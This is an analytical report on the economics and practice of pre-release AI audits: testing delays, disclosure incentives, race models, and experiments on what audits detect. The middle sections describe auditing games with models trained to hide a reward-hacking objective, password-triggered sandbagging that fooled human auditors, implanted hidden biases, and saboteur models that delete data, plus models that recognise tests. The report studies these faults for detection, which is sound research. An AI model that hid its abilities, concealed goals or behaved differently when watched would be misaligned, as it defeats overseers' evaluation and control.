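A developer whose models are almost always in testing need not release fewer of them, because several tests can run at once. Little's law, a theorem about queues, gives the number of tests. In a stable system, the long-run average number of items inside equals the rate at which items arrive multiplied by the average time each one stays. For audits, this means:

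audits in progress = releases per day × days per audit

Suppose a developer releases four models every seven weeks (35 business days) and each needs a test of 20 business days, the length the EU Code gives as an example. On an average day, about 2.3 audits (4/35 × 20) are running. Each model reaches users four weeks later, but after a single pause when the rule begins, the developer still releases four models every seven weeks.

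This result assumes enough auditors. Three teams could handle an average of 2.3 audits at a time with capacity to spare. A single team can finish only 1.75 audits in 35 days, so the developer must either cut its releases to that rate or let the backlog grow by more than two models over the same period.

Auditors also need spare capacity, since releases rarely arrive at even intervals. Suppose one team needs exactly 20 days per test and models arrive at random. A model then waits an average of 10 days before its test begins if the team is busy half the time, 40 days if it is busy 80% of the time, and 90 days if it is busy 90% of the time. To keep delays short, somebody therefore has to pay for auditors who are sometimes idle.

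If every material change to a model during the test restarts the audit, and such changes come at random once every 20 days on average, a 20-day test takes about 34 days to complete. The test takes about 64 days if changes come every 10 days on average. The developer can prevent restarts by freezing the version under test, but later improvements then have to wait for the next audited version.

Tests cannot overlap when each release depends on how users responded to the last one. Four releases in 35 days means one every 8.75 days. If engineers need that long after each launch to study feedback and prepare the next version, a 20-day test lengthens the cycle to 28.75 days, and the developer makes about 1.2 releases in the same period instead of four. This applies more to product updates that respond to complaints than to flagship models, which separate teams can develop in parallel.

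### A break-even rule for one release

Whether a single release should wait depends on what the audit is likely to prevent. Waiting pays when

p × d × H > v × t

Here p is the chance that the model has a serious fault, d is the chance that the audit finds the fault if it exists, and H is the harm avoided by finding the fault before release. For the delay, v is the value lost per day and t is the number of days. The numbers below are invented to show how the rule works.

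| | Fault that engineers can roll back | Fault that nobody can undo |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a serious fault (p) | 5% | 5% |
| Chance that the audit finds it (d) | 60% | 60% |
| Harm avoided (H) | $10 million | $2 billion |
| Expected benefit of the audit | $0.3 million | $60 million |
| Cost of 20 days at $1 million a day | $20 million | $20 million |

In the first case, the audit is worth less than the cost of a third of a day's delay, so the company does better to release the model, monitor it closely and restore the old version if something goes wrong. In the second case, waiting up to 60 days would be worthwhile. With these probabilities, a 20-day wait breaks even when the harm avoided is about $667 million.

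The two cases differ only in H, which depends on how soon someone would notice the fault after release and how much of the damage would remain after a rollback. A chatbot that flatters its users does harm for as long as the faulty version is running, but no rollback can reverse the harm done by a model that helps someone steal medical records. A developer also cannot recall model weights that people have already downloaded. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) makes a similar point about customers who judge a system's safety by watching for failures after release. This "wait and see" approach exposes customers and the public to harm, which is especially worrying when the harm could be irreversible or catastrophic.

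The same rule helps set the length of an audit. In the second case, each extra percentage point of detection is worth 5% × 1% × $2 billion, or $1 million. Testing should therefore continue as long as another day raises the chance of detection by more than one point. Most audits probably find the easiest faults first, so later days are harder to justify.

A company will usually wait less than the public would want. If it expects to bear only a tenth of the $2 billion, through fines, lawsuits and lost customers, its expected benefit from waiting falls to $6 million and it releases at once. It also counts a customer who switches to a rival as a full loss, although the customer still gets a similar service. Askell and colleagues add that a company cannot pay more in damages than it can afford, so it may give too little weight to the largest harms.

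The rule's main weakness is that p and d are hard to estimate for a new kind of system. In 2019, Askell and colleagues considered the ability of developers and regulators to measure the harm from a particular AI system "extremely limited". An error in p can change the decision. If the true chance of an irreversible fault is 1% instead of 5%, the expected benefit falls to $12 million, which is less than the cost of the 20-day wait.

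### Why companies disclose voluntarily, and why they stop

A disclosure duty adds little burden if companies would have published the information anyway. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, set out conditions under which they would. In one of his examples, a seller knows how many apples are in a box that holds up to 100, and may keep quiet but may not lie. If the seller says the box has at least six apples, buyers conclude it has exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said seven and charged more. Buyers take silence to mean the box is empty. A seller with any apples therefore does best to state the true number.

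Sellers with the best products disclose their quality first, because they do not want buyers to mistake their products for average ones. Buyers then assume that the sellers who stay silent have worse products, so the next-best sellers disclose too, and this continues until only the worst sellers have nothing to gain from disclosing. Economists call this process unravelling. If the AI market worked this way, customers would treat a missing safety test as a failed one, and developers would publish their results even if the law only banned lying.

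Grossman's result holds only if outsiders can verify a seller's claims at negligible cost. Many claims about AI are harder to verify. Simula, for example, had difficulty reproducing the strongest results in Anthropic's system card. Audits can make voluntary disclosure more credible by verifying some of these claims. Grossman also considers products whose quality buyers cannot check but whose breakdowns they can observe. For these products, a full warranty can protect buyers in place of disclosure. The seller does best to offer one whatever the product's quality, because buyers treat anything less as an attempt to mislead them. An AI developer could similarly promise to compensate business customers for certain failures, but this would not protect people who have no contract with the developer.

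Buyers need the time and expertise to use what sellers disclose. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) analyses a salesman who has several facts about a product and can withhold any of them but cannot misreport them. If the buyer can detect that something is missing, the salesman discloses everything relevant, because the buyer would assume the worst about anything withheld. If the buyer can absorb only a limited number of facts, the salesman reports the most favourable ones. Suppose a developer has run 40 tests and its customers will read about ten. It would publish its ten best results. Sensible customers would not be deceived, because they would assume that the other 30 results were no better than the worst of those ten, but they would know less than they could. A standard list of tests, not chosen by the developer, would prevent this selection.

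Unravelling also stops when disclosure helps rivals. Robert Verrecchia's 1983 model adds a fixed cost of disclosing, which economists usually interpret as the value of a secret to competitors. In slides on the model, Zhu notes that a cost of zero reproduces Grossman's result. With a positive cost, only companies whose news is good enough disclose it.

As disclosure becomes more expensive, silence becomes weaker evidence of a bad product, because more good sellers stay silent too. For example, if products are equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100 and disclosure costs the seller 10, sellers with products worth more than 20 disclose and those with products worth less stay silent. Buyers value a silent seller's product at 10, the average for the silent group, so a seller whose product is worth exactly 20 gets 10 by staying silent and 20 minus 10 by disclosing. If the cost rises to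 30, the threshold rises to 60, and at a cost of 50 nobody discloses.

This gives the strongest economic case for a disclosure duty, but it also explains the duty's cost, since the information reaches rivals as well as customers. A confidential audit, as Brundage and colleagues propose, avoids part of this conflict. Zhu points out that the cost of disclosure may decline over time, which lowers the threshold for disclosure, so a company may willingly publish next year what it would hide today. For details that matter mainly to researchers, a later deadline could therefore achieve much of the benefit at a lower cost.

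Companies may also withhold information that is useless to rivals. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* offers two theories of why managers do so. Buyers learn less from a company's silence when they don't know whether it has anything to disclose. If half of all sellers in the example above had never tested their products, and buyers could not tell which, a seller with a test result below about 41 would hide it even if disclosure were free. Requiring companies to publish any test results they have would then give them a reason to avoid testing, a problem that regulators could avoid by requiring companies to run specified tests and publish the results.

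### Why a race can reduce safety

The break-even rule treats v, the value lost per day, as fixed, but in a race v depends on what competitors do. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models an extreme case in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

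Each team also has a level of "enmity", e, which ranges from 0 (it doesn't care who wins) to 1 (it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster). If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, each of the n teams chooses a safety level of µ/(e × n), capped at 1. A small cut in safety improves a team's chance of winning, but it adds danger only if that team wins. With more teams, each is less likely to win and so gives less weight to the danger of its own AI.

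When µ (the importance of capability relative to corner-cutting) and e (the enmity between teams) both equal 1, the chance of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving the enmity lowers it to zero for two teams and 60% for five. The danger also falls as µ rises. These percentages follow from the assumptions and are not forecasts, but they show what makes a race dangerous: many competitors, a large reward for beating them and a large advantage from skipping precautions.

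The model describes a single race with a finish line. Commercial AI looks more like what Askell and colleagues call a perpetual race, in which companies try to stay ahead indefinitely. They still expect competition to put pressure on safety if being first brings at least a moderate advantage. That advantage is uncertain, since a company that enters later can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. If the advantage is small, a testing delay does a company little harm, and competition gives it less reason to skip testing.

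Competition can improve safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a supply chain in which one provider sells a language model to several competing firms that build products on it. Competition generally leads these firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The provider may invest too little, because it does not receive the full value its safety work creates for others. If so, requirements should do more good when applied to the provider than when applied to the firms.

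### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues found that more information about capability can make a race more dangerous. In their two-team example, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to about 67%, whether each team learns only its own capability or both teams' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to compensate, and a leader that sees a close rival cuts its precautions. By this reasoning, publishing capability scores could increase the pressure to release quickly.

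Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion with a model in which firms can respond to each other over time. Two firms choose how fast to develop, from a pause to full speed. A "safety threshold", which represents progress in alignment research or institutional preparation, rises at a fixed, slower rate. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end all their profits. Each firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's.

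The outcome depends on how large that risk is. At low risk, both firms race. At high risk, a firm gains from slowing down for a while even if its rival keeps racing, so permanent racing is no longer stable. At intermediate risk, two outcomes are stable. Either both firms race or both keep pace with the safety threshold. Each firm would earn more if both kept pace, but neither can bring this about just by slowing down.

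A firm that can develop models in secret for some months can build a lead that rivals cannot quickly erase, so the prospect of a later race deters it less. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from revealing internal progress, for example through embedded assessors, who are outside evaluators working inside a company with nearly the same access as an employee. They mention METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Such transparency does not help when the risk is so low that both firms would race anyway.

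The two models give different results because they make different assumptions about time. In the older model, teams make one choice and never see how the others react, so information can only lead them to take more risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's newer model, a firm that speeds up provokes a response from its rival, and information makes that response faster. The newer model is closer to the AI industry, where companies release systems repeatedly and watch each other's releases. But both models cover only the disclosure of capability, while most transparency requirements also cover safety measures.

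Audits might also reduce racing indirectly. If auditors' findings teach the whole industry how to build safer systems, safety would improve faster, and Fudenberg and Koh show that faster safety progress makes it easier for firms to keep pace with the threshold. The recent models leave out this possible benefit. Fudenberg and Koh fix the rate at which safety improves, and so does *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model of two identical competitors racing towards artificial general intelligence.

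### When regulating a race helps or harms

A rule that slows a race can also do harm if society loses more from the delay than it gains in safety. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) examines when this happens. In its model, a developer that follows safety procedures pays a cost and moves at speed 1. A developer that ignores them avoids the cost and moves at a higher speed, s, but risks a setback that wipes out all its gains. The probability of this setback is p_r for a developer that always ignores safety. Developers gradually copy whichever strategy earns more.

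If the prize for winning is large and close, the results fall into three zones. With s = 1.5, meaning that unsafe developers are 50% faster, the boundaries are:

| Chance of a setback | Best for developers as a group | What developers do | Effect of enforcing safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Speed | Ignore safety | Harmful: it delays useful progress |
| 33% to 78% | Safety | Ignore safety | Helpful |
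| Above 78% | Safety | Follow safety | Little or none |

Above the lower boundary, 1 − 1/s, the setbacks outweigh the benefit of extra speed for the developers as a group. Caution is also better for the individual developer above the upper boundary, 1 − 1/(3s). With more than two teams, the middle zone expands and the top zone disappears, since a larger group is more likely to include one unsafe team that wins the race.

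These boundaries change when the safety procedure takes less time. If skipping it makes a developer only 10% faster, caution is better for the group once the chance of a setback exceeds 9%, instead of 33%, and developers choose caution on their own above about 70%. Shortening an audit without making it less effective therefore widens the range of cases in which requiring it does more good than harm.

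Han and colleagues find that most developers follow safety procedures without pressure when the prize is far away and their income comes mainly from each round. Strict monitoring can then discourage risks that would benefit the group. An established business product may fit this case, while flagship competition may be more like a race for a nearby prize.

These results understate the case for regulation in some cases because the model measures welfare by the developers' average earnings. It counts harm to the public only when that harm reduces those earnings. Regulation is harmful in the model when the chance of a setback is 20%, yet hardly anyone would accept that chance if the setback were a disaster for people outside the industry. Han and colleagues checked a version in which the setback also hurts other competitors, and the boundaries for a close prize stayed the same, but that version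 still leaves out harm to the public.

The model also assumes that developers copy success fairly mechanically. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) compares how people and leading language models play a related game from earlier work by Domingos and Han. A safe choice moves a company forward by 1 step and an unsafe one by 1.5, but the chance of losing everything grows with the number of unsafe choices. The race lasts nine rounds on average, over which a company that is always unsafe covers 13.5 steps and one that is always safe covers 9. People varied more in how they played, while the language models tended towards extreme strategies. This is a reason for some caution about predictions that depend on everyone adapting in the same way.

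### Common rules and unilateral promises

A company that promises to test for four weeks may lose customers to rivals that do not, but if all of them have to wait four weeks, their order in the market stays roughly the same. Askell and colleagues therefore describe safety in a race as a collective action problem. Each company gains by cutting its own precautions, but if all do so, they end up in much the same positions with riskier products.

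Suppose that in the break-even example, $800,000 of the $1 million lost per day comes from customers who choose a rival and $200,000 from sales that happen later. A unilateral promise to wait 20 days costs the company $20 million. A rule that imposes the same wait on every competitor costs each company about $4 million, because customers have no faster rival to switch to. The harm needed to justify the wait falls from $667 million to about $133 million.

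Fudenberg and Koh's model gives a similar result without invented sales figures, though its units are abstract. In one of their examples, a firm with a small lead earns 0.345 by racing and 0.340 if it slows down alone before resuming the race, a loss of about 1.5%. Their formulas imply that two equally advanced firms at the safety threshold would each earn 0.40 by keeping pace together and 0.345 by racing, so joint restraint raises profits by 16%. At this intermediate level of risk, regulators mainly have to assure each firm that the other will comply with a common rule. If the risk to the firms were lower, each would gain by breaking the rule, and regulators would have to enforce it against both.

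*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the incentive to race into a preference for earlier profits, the danger that each developer imposes on others, and the contest between developers. A common rule that makes all developers wait equally long addresses only the contest. Each company would still want its revenue sooner, and it would still ignore part of the harm to others unless liability or fines made it pay.

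Exempting some competitors from the rule restores part of the cost of a unilateral promise. If a quarter of the customers who would otherwise have left can still switch to an exempt rival, the 20-day wait costs $8 million instead of $4 million. If all of them can, the cost returns to $20 million. Exempt rivals may also gain enough from speed to take the lead, which would leave the market with products that are less tested than before. Similarly, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* cites work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026) in which an industry split among more developers puts more of its resources into speed.

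Which companies a rule covers matters as much as how long it delays them. Askell and colleagues warned that AI companies can relocate fairly easily, so national regulation might lead countries to compete for them with weaker rules. A law that applies to everyone who sells in a market, as the EU's does, gives companies less reason to move. It cannot stop a rival from launching elsewhere first, which matters little to a developer focused on Europe but could hurt one that sells worldwide. Exemptions for small companies also leave some competitors within the market uncovered. Removing these exemptions would reduce the advantage of staying outside the rule, but would also impose the fixed costs of compliance on the firms least able to pay them, and could protect the largest developers from competition.

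## Experiments on what audits and documentation achieve

The chance that an audit finds a serious fault (d in the break-even rule) is hard to estimate from ordinary products because nobody knows how many faults the auditors missed. Researchers therefore run auditing games, in which they plant a fault in a model and ask auditors to find it without telling them what it is.

### Four teams and one hidden objective

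In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an auditing game that several later studies have copied. They trained a language model in reward hacking (meeting the letter of a task while ignoring its purpose) and then trained it not to reveal this objective. Four teams investigated the model without being told its objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four found it.

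Skilled people can therefore uncover an objective that a model has learned to hide, but four teams are too few to show how often they would succeed. If every team had the same chance of success, three successes in four tries would be consistent with a success rate anywhere between about 19% and 99%. The game also involved only one fault, which researchers had implanted, and faults that arise by accident in commercial training may be easier or harder to find.

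A human team can play only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes giving the same game to an AI agent, which can start afresh any number of times. The agent could chat with the model, search its training data by meaning, and use interpretability tools, which translate parts of a model's internal computation into readable terms. In one example, these tools suggested that the model recommended bottled water too often, and the agent then confirmed it. A single agent won the game 13% of the time. It tended to stick with an early guess, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. Both rates may be lower for other faults, because Anthropic used this game to develop the agent as well as to test it.

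Repeated rounds of the game let the researchers compare tools. Interpretability and searching the training data proved key to winning. An auditor with black-box access can do neither, so the game is evidence that black-box audits can miss a fault that deeper access would expose. Experiments with more varied faults have produced less clear results.

### The argument over access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) makes the general case against relying on black-box tests. A model has too many possible inputs to test them all, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. They can easily miss a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. They also cannot test a model separately from the filters around it. A developer that knows the tests can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

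With white-box access, auditors can calculate which changes to an input are most likely to provoke a failure. They can also train the model a little further to check for dangerous abilities it does not normally display. Casper and colleagues also recommend "outside-the-box" access to the developer's code, training data, documentation and internal test results, which helps auditors choose their tests and trace a fault to its cause. Casper and colleagues want auditors to state what access they had, because a clean result means less if the auditors could only ask the model questions.

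While lobbying on the draft AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues, who cite this claim, call it unsubstantiated. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) takes a more moderate position and treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Such access lets auditors query an AI system repeatedly to see how it would behave in practice, and it carries fewer risks for the developer than deeper access. The paper leaves open which cases need deeper access.

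*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes the risks that external access poses to developers. Evaluators who can see the probabilities a model assigns to words may be able to infer its size and architecture. Those who learn how to bypass its safety filters hold information that criminals would want. Evaluators who work for several developers may also unintentionally pass know-how from one to another. The developer's staff must spend time setting up and supervising the access.

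Most of these risks have known remedies. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors either run their analyses through an interface on the developer's computers, so that they can't copy the weights, or work in a secure room under a legal agreement. Charnock and colleagues also suggest accounts that expire automatically, logs of everything an evaluator does, and one staff member to coordinate the audit. A developer could set up most of these safeguards once and reuse them, so they should delay the first audit more than later ones.

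Charnock and colleagues also suggest matching auditors' access to how much a release changes the system: black-box access and basic information for a minor update, "grey-box" access (a limited view of the internals, such as word probabilities) for a large gain in capability, and white-box access for a step change. Frequent small releases would then need only the quickest kind of audit. The weakness is that somebody must judge the size of a change before the auditors have tested it.

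### A game that the auditors lost

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested whether human auditors could detect sandbagging, in which a model conceals its true abilities during tests. A red team trained five models, two of which performed badly on some tests unless the input contained a password. The other three did not sandbag, but the red team could give any of the five distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A blue team of three or four people had to identify which models were sandbagging.

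In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours. It read transcripts, varied its prompts and used probes, which are simple detectors that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three models that weren't sandbagging. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, and it classified two correctly. Random guessing would average 2.5.

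Black-box methods failed because the red team had trained the sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model. The probes correctly flagged one sandbagger, but the distracting habits also triggered them. The most effective method was to train a model on a single correct answer to a test question. This always restored a sandbagger's full performance, and it exposed the one that the blue team had missed. It sometimes also raised the scores of models that were not sandbagging, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

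A developer that cannot tell which models are sandbagging can still use this method by training every model this way before measuring dangerous abilities. This makes the measurement more accurate whether or not a model is sandbagging, and Taylor and colleagues recommend it for the short term. They warn that models which hide their abilities for their own reasons may resist such training better than models with a password. With one blue team and so few models, the study cannot give reliable detection rates.

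### Automated audits

Human audits on this scale are hard to repeat for every release, so several groups have tried to automate them. Anthropic released the best-known tool, Petri, in October 2025. A researcher writes a short description of a situation, such as an AI system discovering fraud at the company where it is deployed. An auditor model then plays the users and simulates the tools in a conversation with the model under test, and a judge model scores the transcript for deception, flattery and other faults. Anthropic published results for 14 models in 111 situations with the first release, and said that testing a new idea took only minutes of human work.

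Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to measure how well such agents find faults. They made 56 copies of one language model and implanted one of 14 behaviours in each, such as flattery, invented citations or a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They used two methods of implanting the behaviour and two of training the model not to admit it. An investigating agent, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote up to 25,000 tokens (roughly 19,000 words) per audit and then made ten guesses. The researchers counted the audit as a success if any guess was right. They audited each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, making 11,648 audits.

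| Tools | Hidden behaviour found |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, with many generated texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, with many generated prompts for the model to write as a user | 53.2% |
| Chat, with many generated openings that the model's answer must continue | 51.6% |
| Chat, with Petri's results from its standard situations | 30.9% |
| Chat, with internal adjustments meant to make the model honest (white-box) | 22.3% |

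The three best tools are all black-box, which seems to contradict Casper and colleagues. But these tools require more control than an ordinary chat window offers, since the auditor must be able to remove the chat format or write the start of the model's answer. One model, for example, praised the work of Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. When the agent had the model write messages as a user, it wrote as users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and this led the agent to discover the favouritism in 15 of 16 audits. None of the white-box tools helped the agent find it.

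The agent also used the white-box tools poorly. It received long, noisy descriptions of the model's internal activity and often failed to turn a good clue into the right guess. The honesty adjustments made some models admit to faults they did not have, and the agent followed these false leads. A more capable agent might do better with the same tools, so these results are weak evidence against giving auditors deeper access.

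The agent's success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Across all tools, the agent found 51.3% of behaviours in the easiest group of models and 22.2% in the hardest, where no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which group a commercial model with an accidental fault would resemble, so the 58% for the best tool is a poor estimate of d for a real audit.

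Deeper access helped much more in *Distill to Detect* (Talaei, Chinta and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave small models a hidden preference, either for owls or for the soft drink Fanta, that appeared only when someone raised the subject. Petri, with instructions adapted to look for such preferences, found the owl bias in 37% of sessions and the Fanta bias in 33%. The AuditBench agent found them in 13% and 17%.

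The researchers then took the original model that the biased one was made from and attached a small add-on, which they trained to copy the biased model's word probabilities on 5,000 unrelated prompts. The add-on was too small to copy every difference between the two models, so it mostly learned the strongest one, which was the bias. The combined model showed the preference much more openly. Petri's detection rate rose to 70% for owls and 100% for Fanta, and the AuditBench agent's rose to 30% and 67%.

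An outside auditor could use this method only if the developer supplied both the word probabilities and the earlier model, which few customers of a closed commercial model could obtain. The method may also work unusually well on these biases. Talaei and colleagues attribute part of its success to a similarity between how they implanted the bias and how the add-on works, though they report similar amplification in some other settings.

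### False alarms and human review

AuditBench cannot measure how often an agent wrongly flags a model with no planted behaviour, because every model in it has one and the agent can make nine wrong guesses without penalty. Anthropic did include models without planted behaviours when it tested an agent that writes its own tests for a given behaviour, and in 88% of runs these tests distinguished models with the behaviour from those without it. Another Anthropic agent, which searches broadly for anything worrying, found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to read through the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

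A blind test of Anthropic's own pre-release audit showed the need for a human reader even more clearly. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and added two models without this training. Petri generated about 2,100 transcripts from some 700 situations. One researcher, who does the same job in real audits, then had two hours to identify which of the five models were saboteurs, and classified all five correctly.

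The automated agent alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually flagged the incriminating transcripts of the other two, but these did not stand out in the averages or the overall summary because all five models misbehaved in minor ways. The researcher found them by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. Treutlein and colleagues note that the averages would have been enough if the sound models had behaved as well as Anthropic's commercial ones.

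The two hours of human reading came to 24 minutes for each of the five models, far less than in the sandbagging game, but the task was easier because the saboteurs did not try to hide, and some stated their intentions outright. Treutlein and colleagues expect a model whose sabotage looks like honest mistakes to be much harder to detect.

### Models that recognise a test

Many capable models can detect when someone is testing them and may then behave better than they would in ordinary use. A clean audit would then overstate their safety. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes two attempts to reduce this problem. The developers made the test situations more plausible and added a filter that makes the auditor model rewrite any unrealistic message before sending it. Together, these changes cut the rate at which Claude models said they were in a test by a median of 47.3%. The developers had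 no firm evidence on whether the changes also reduced how often models recognised a test without mentioning it.

Several models took fewer surprising actions on their own initiative when the tests were more realistic, probably because they overlooked the less conspicuous temptations. This is a drawback because a low score can then mean either that a model is well behaved or that it had too little opportunity to misbehave.

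Material from real products also makes tests more realistic. When researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code for audits of reward hacking, the measured realism rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The rate of reward hacking did not change significantly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, says in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it used Petri to build a more realistic test environment, which simulates a coding agent at work inside an AI company. Petri's third version, which Anthropic announced when it handed the tool to the non-profit Meridian Labs, has an add-on that runs tests with a model's real system prompt and surrounding software. Outside auditors can use such an add-on fully only if the developer shares those materials, which is another reason for the outside-the-box access that Casper and colleagues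 recommend.

### Testing time and weekly releases

We can learn little from these experiments about how many faults a shorter audit would miss. The sandbagging game had phases of different lengths, but the permitted methods also changed, so we cannot attribute the improvement in the second phase to the extra time. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious weaknesses, because they lack time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. Their argument is reasonable and based on experience, but they did not measure the effect. They add that a model may change so much during a 20-day test that the evaluators' version no longer matches the one on sale.

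Automated audits succeed more often when they use more agents or sessions. Pooling many agents tripled Anthropic's success rate in the hidden-objective game. In the experiment with hidden preferences, each session had a 37% chance of finding the owl bias, which implies a 90% chance that at least one of five independent sessions finds it. But those sessions may also produce several wrong suspicions, and an auditor who doesn't know the answer cannot tell which suspicion is right. Talaei and colleagues consider it unreliable to flag a model whenever a single session reports a bias.

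Machine audits are fast enough for weekly releases. Petri's second version produces 362 conversations per model, many of which can run at once, and a person can read the worst of them in an afternoon. False alarms are the harder problem. Suppose a developer releases a model every week, 5% of releases have a serious fault, and the audit finds 60% of those faults, as in the break-even example. Suppose also that it wrongly flags 10% of sound releases. In a year, the audit would catch one or two faulty releases, miss about one and stop about five sound ones. If engineers need a week to clear each false alarm, the developer loses about five weeks a year, a delay that the break-even rule leaves out.

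Weekly automated audits therefore look practical as a check for open misbehaviour, with a person reading the worst transcripts. Detection rates for concealed faults are too low and too variable for a clean result to be strong evidence that a model has none. A developer could run the automated audit on every release and a longer investigation on selected versions.

### Tools that help developers write model cards

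Experiments on model cards have tried either to prompt people to write better ones or to have software write them.

Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2022), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, took the first approach after finding that most public model cards fell well short of the original proposal. They built DocML, an extension to the notebook software data scientists use to develop models. It prompts users to fill in the sections of a model card as they work, especially those on ethics, and helps them keep the card up to date. In a laboratory study with 16 participants, those with the tool adopted better documentation habits and thought more deliberately about ethical concerns. The study was too small to show whether people would keep up these habits under a release deadline.

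Software that writes the card saves more time. *Automatic Generation of Model and Data Cards* (2024) describes an early system, CardGen, that finds relevant passages and has a language model summarise them. Cards written by GPT-3.5 averaged about 200 words and scored 90.8 for relevance, while the retrieved passages alone averaged 614 words and scored 81.3. But GPT-3.5 also assigned the scores, so the evaluation was not independent. *MetaGAI* (2026) provides a larger set of cards for testing such systems, and human experts helped validate it.

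*Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (Toma, Grewal and Bezemer, 2026) checked the accuracy of model cards written by a language model. The language model used the files and research papers of 48 popular models to write new cards for them. All 48 already had long, detailed cards. Of the new cards, 26 (54%) were entirely correct. The rest typically had one inaccurate section, often because a statement did not match its cited source or because the language model had speculated. The new cards differed most from the originals in sections that call for judgement, such as caveats and recommendations.

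The research paper affected the quality of the cards more than any other input, while technical configuration files added very little. The software is therefore less useful for fast releases, because routine updates seldom come with a paper. It could fill in the version number and test scores from the developer's records, but a person would still have to work out what the update changes for users. Gebru and colleagues' objection to automated datasheets also applies, since a developer who never writes the section on risks may never think about them.

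A complete and accurate model card is useful only if it changes what people do. Bhat and colleagues studied the people who write cards, and Toma and colleagues compared generated text with existing cards and source documents. Neither experiment tested whether buyers with a better card choose a more suitable model or avoid a harmful use. Researchers could test this by giving two groups of buyers the same models with different cards and comparing their choices.

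## Measurements of what developers publish and how long testers get

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which a team led from Stanford University has produced three times since 2023, is the most detailed measurement of what developers publish. "Foundation model" is the researchers' term for roughly what EU law calls a general-purpose AI model.

### How the transparency index works

The team scores each company on 100 indicators for its main model, each a yes-or-no question worth one point. In the 2025 edition, 34 questions concern the resources that went into the model, such as training data, computing and human labour. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its abilities, its risks and how the company releases it, and 36 concern what happens once people use it. One question is whether the developer tested the model's risks before release and published the results when it released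 the model.

For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), two researchers judged every answer separately and agreed on 89.4% of them. The companies then saw their draft scores and could object or supply more information, which raised the average by almost 10 points. A company's score therefore depends partly on how much effort it puts into the index.

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Lowest | Highest |
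|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 12 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 33 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 14 | 95 |

The average score rose in 2024 mostly because the researchers changed how they collected information. They searched for public information themselves for the first edition, but for the second they asked companies to send reports, which the researchers then published. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) reports that facts companies released for the first time during this process added 14.2 points to the average, about two-thirds of the increase. That information is now public, but the companies provided it in response to a single request, which is different from documenting every release.

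### Why the average fell in 2025

About two-thirds of the 17-point fall in 2025 came from a change in which companies the researchers scored. Five companies that had averaged about 63 points left the index. Four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged about 22. The nine companies in both editions fell by only 6 points on average, from 55 to 49, and they moved in different directions:

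| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 | −9 |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | −2 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | −14 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | −37 |

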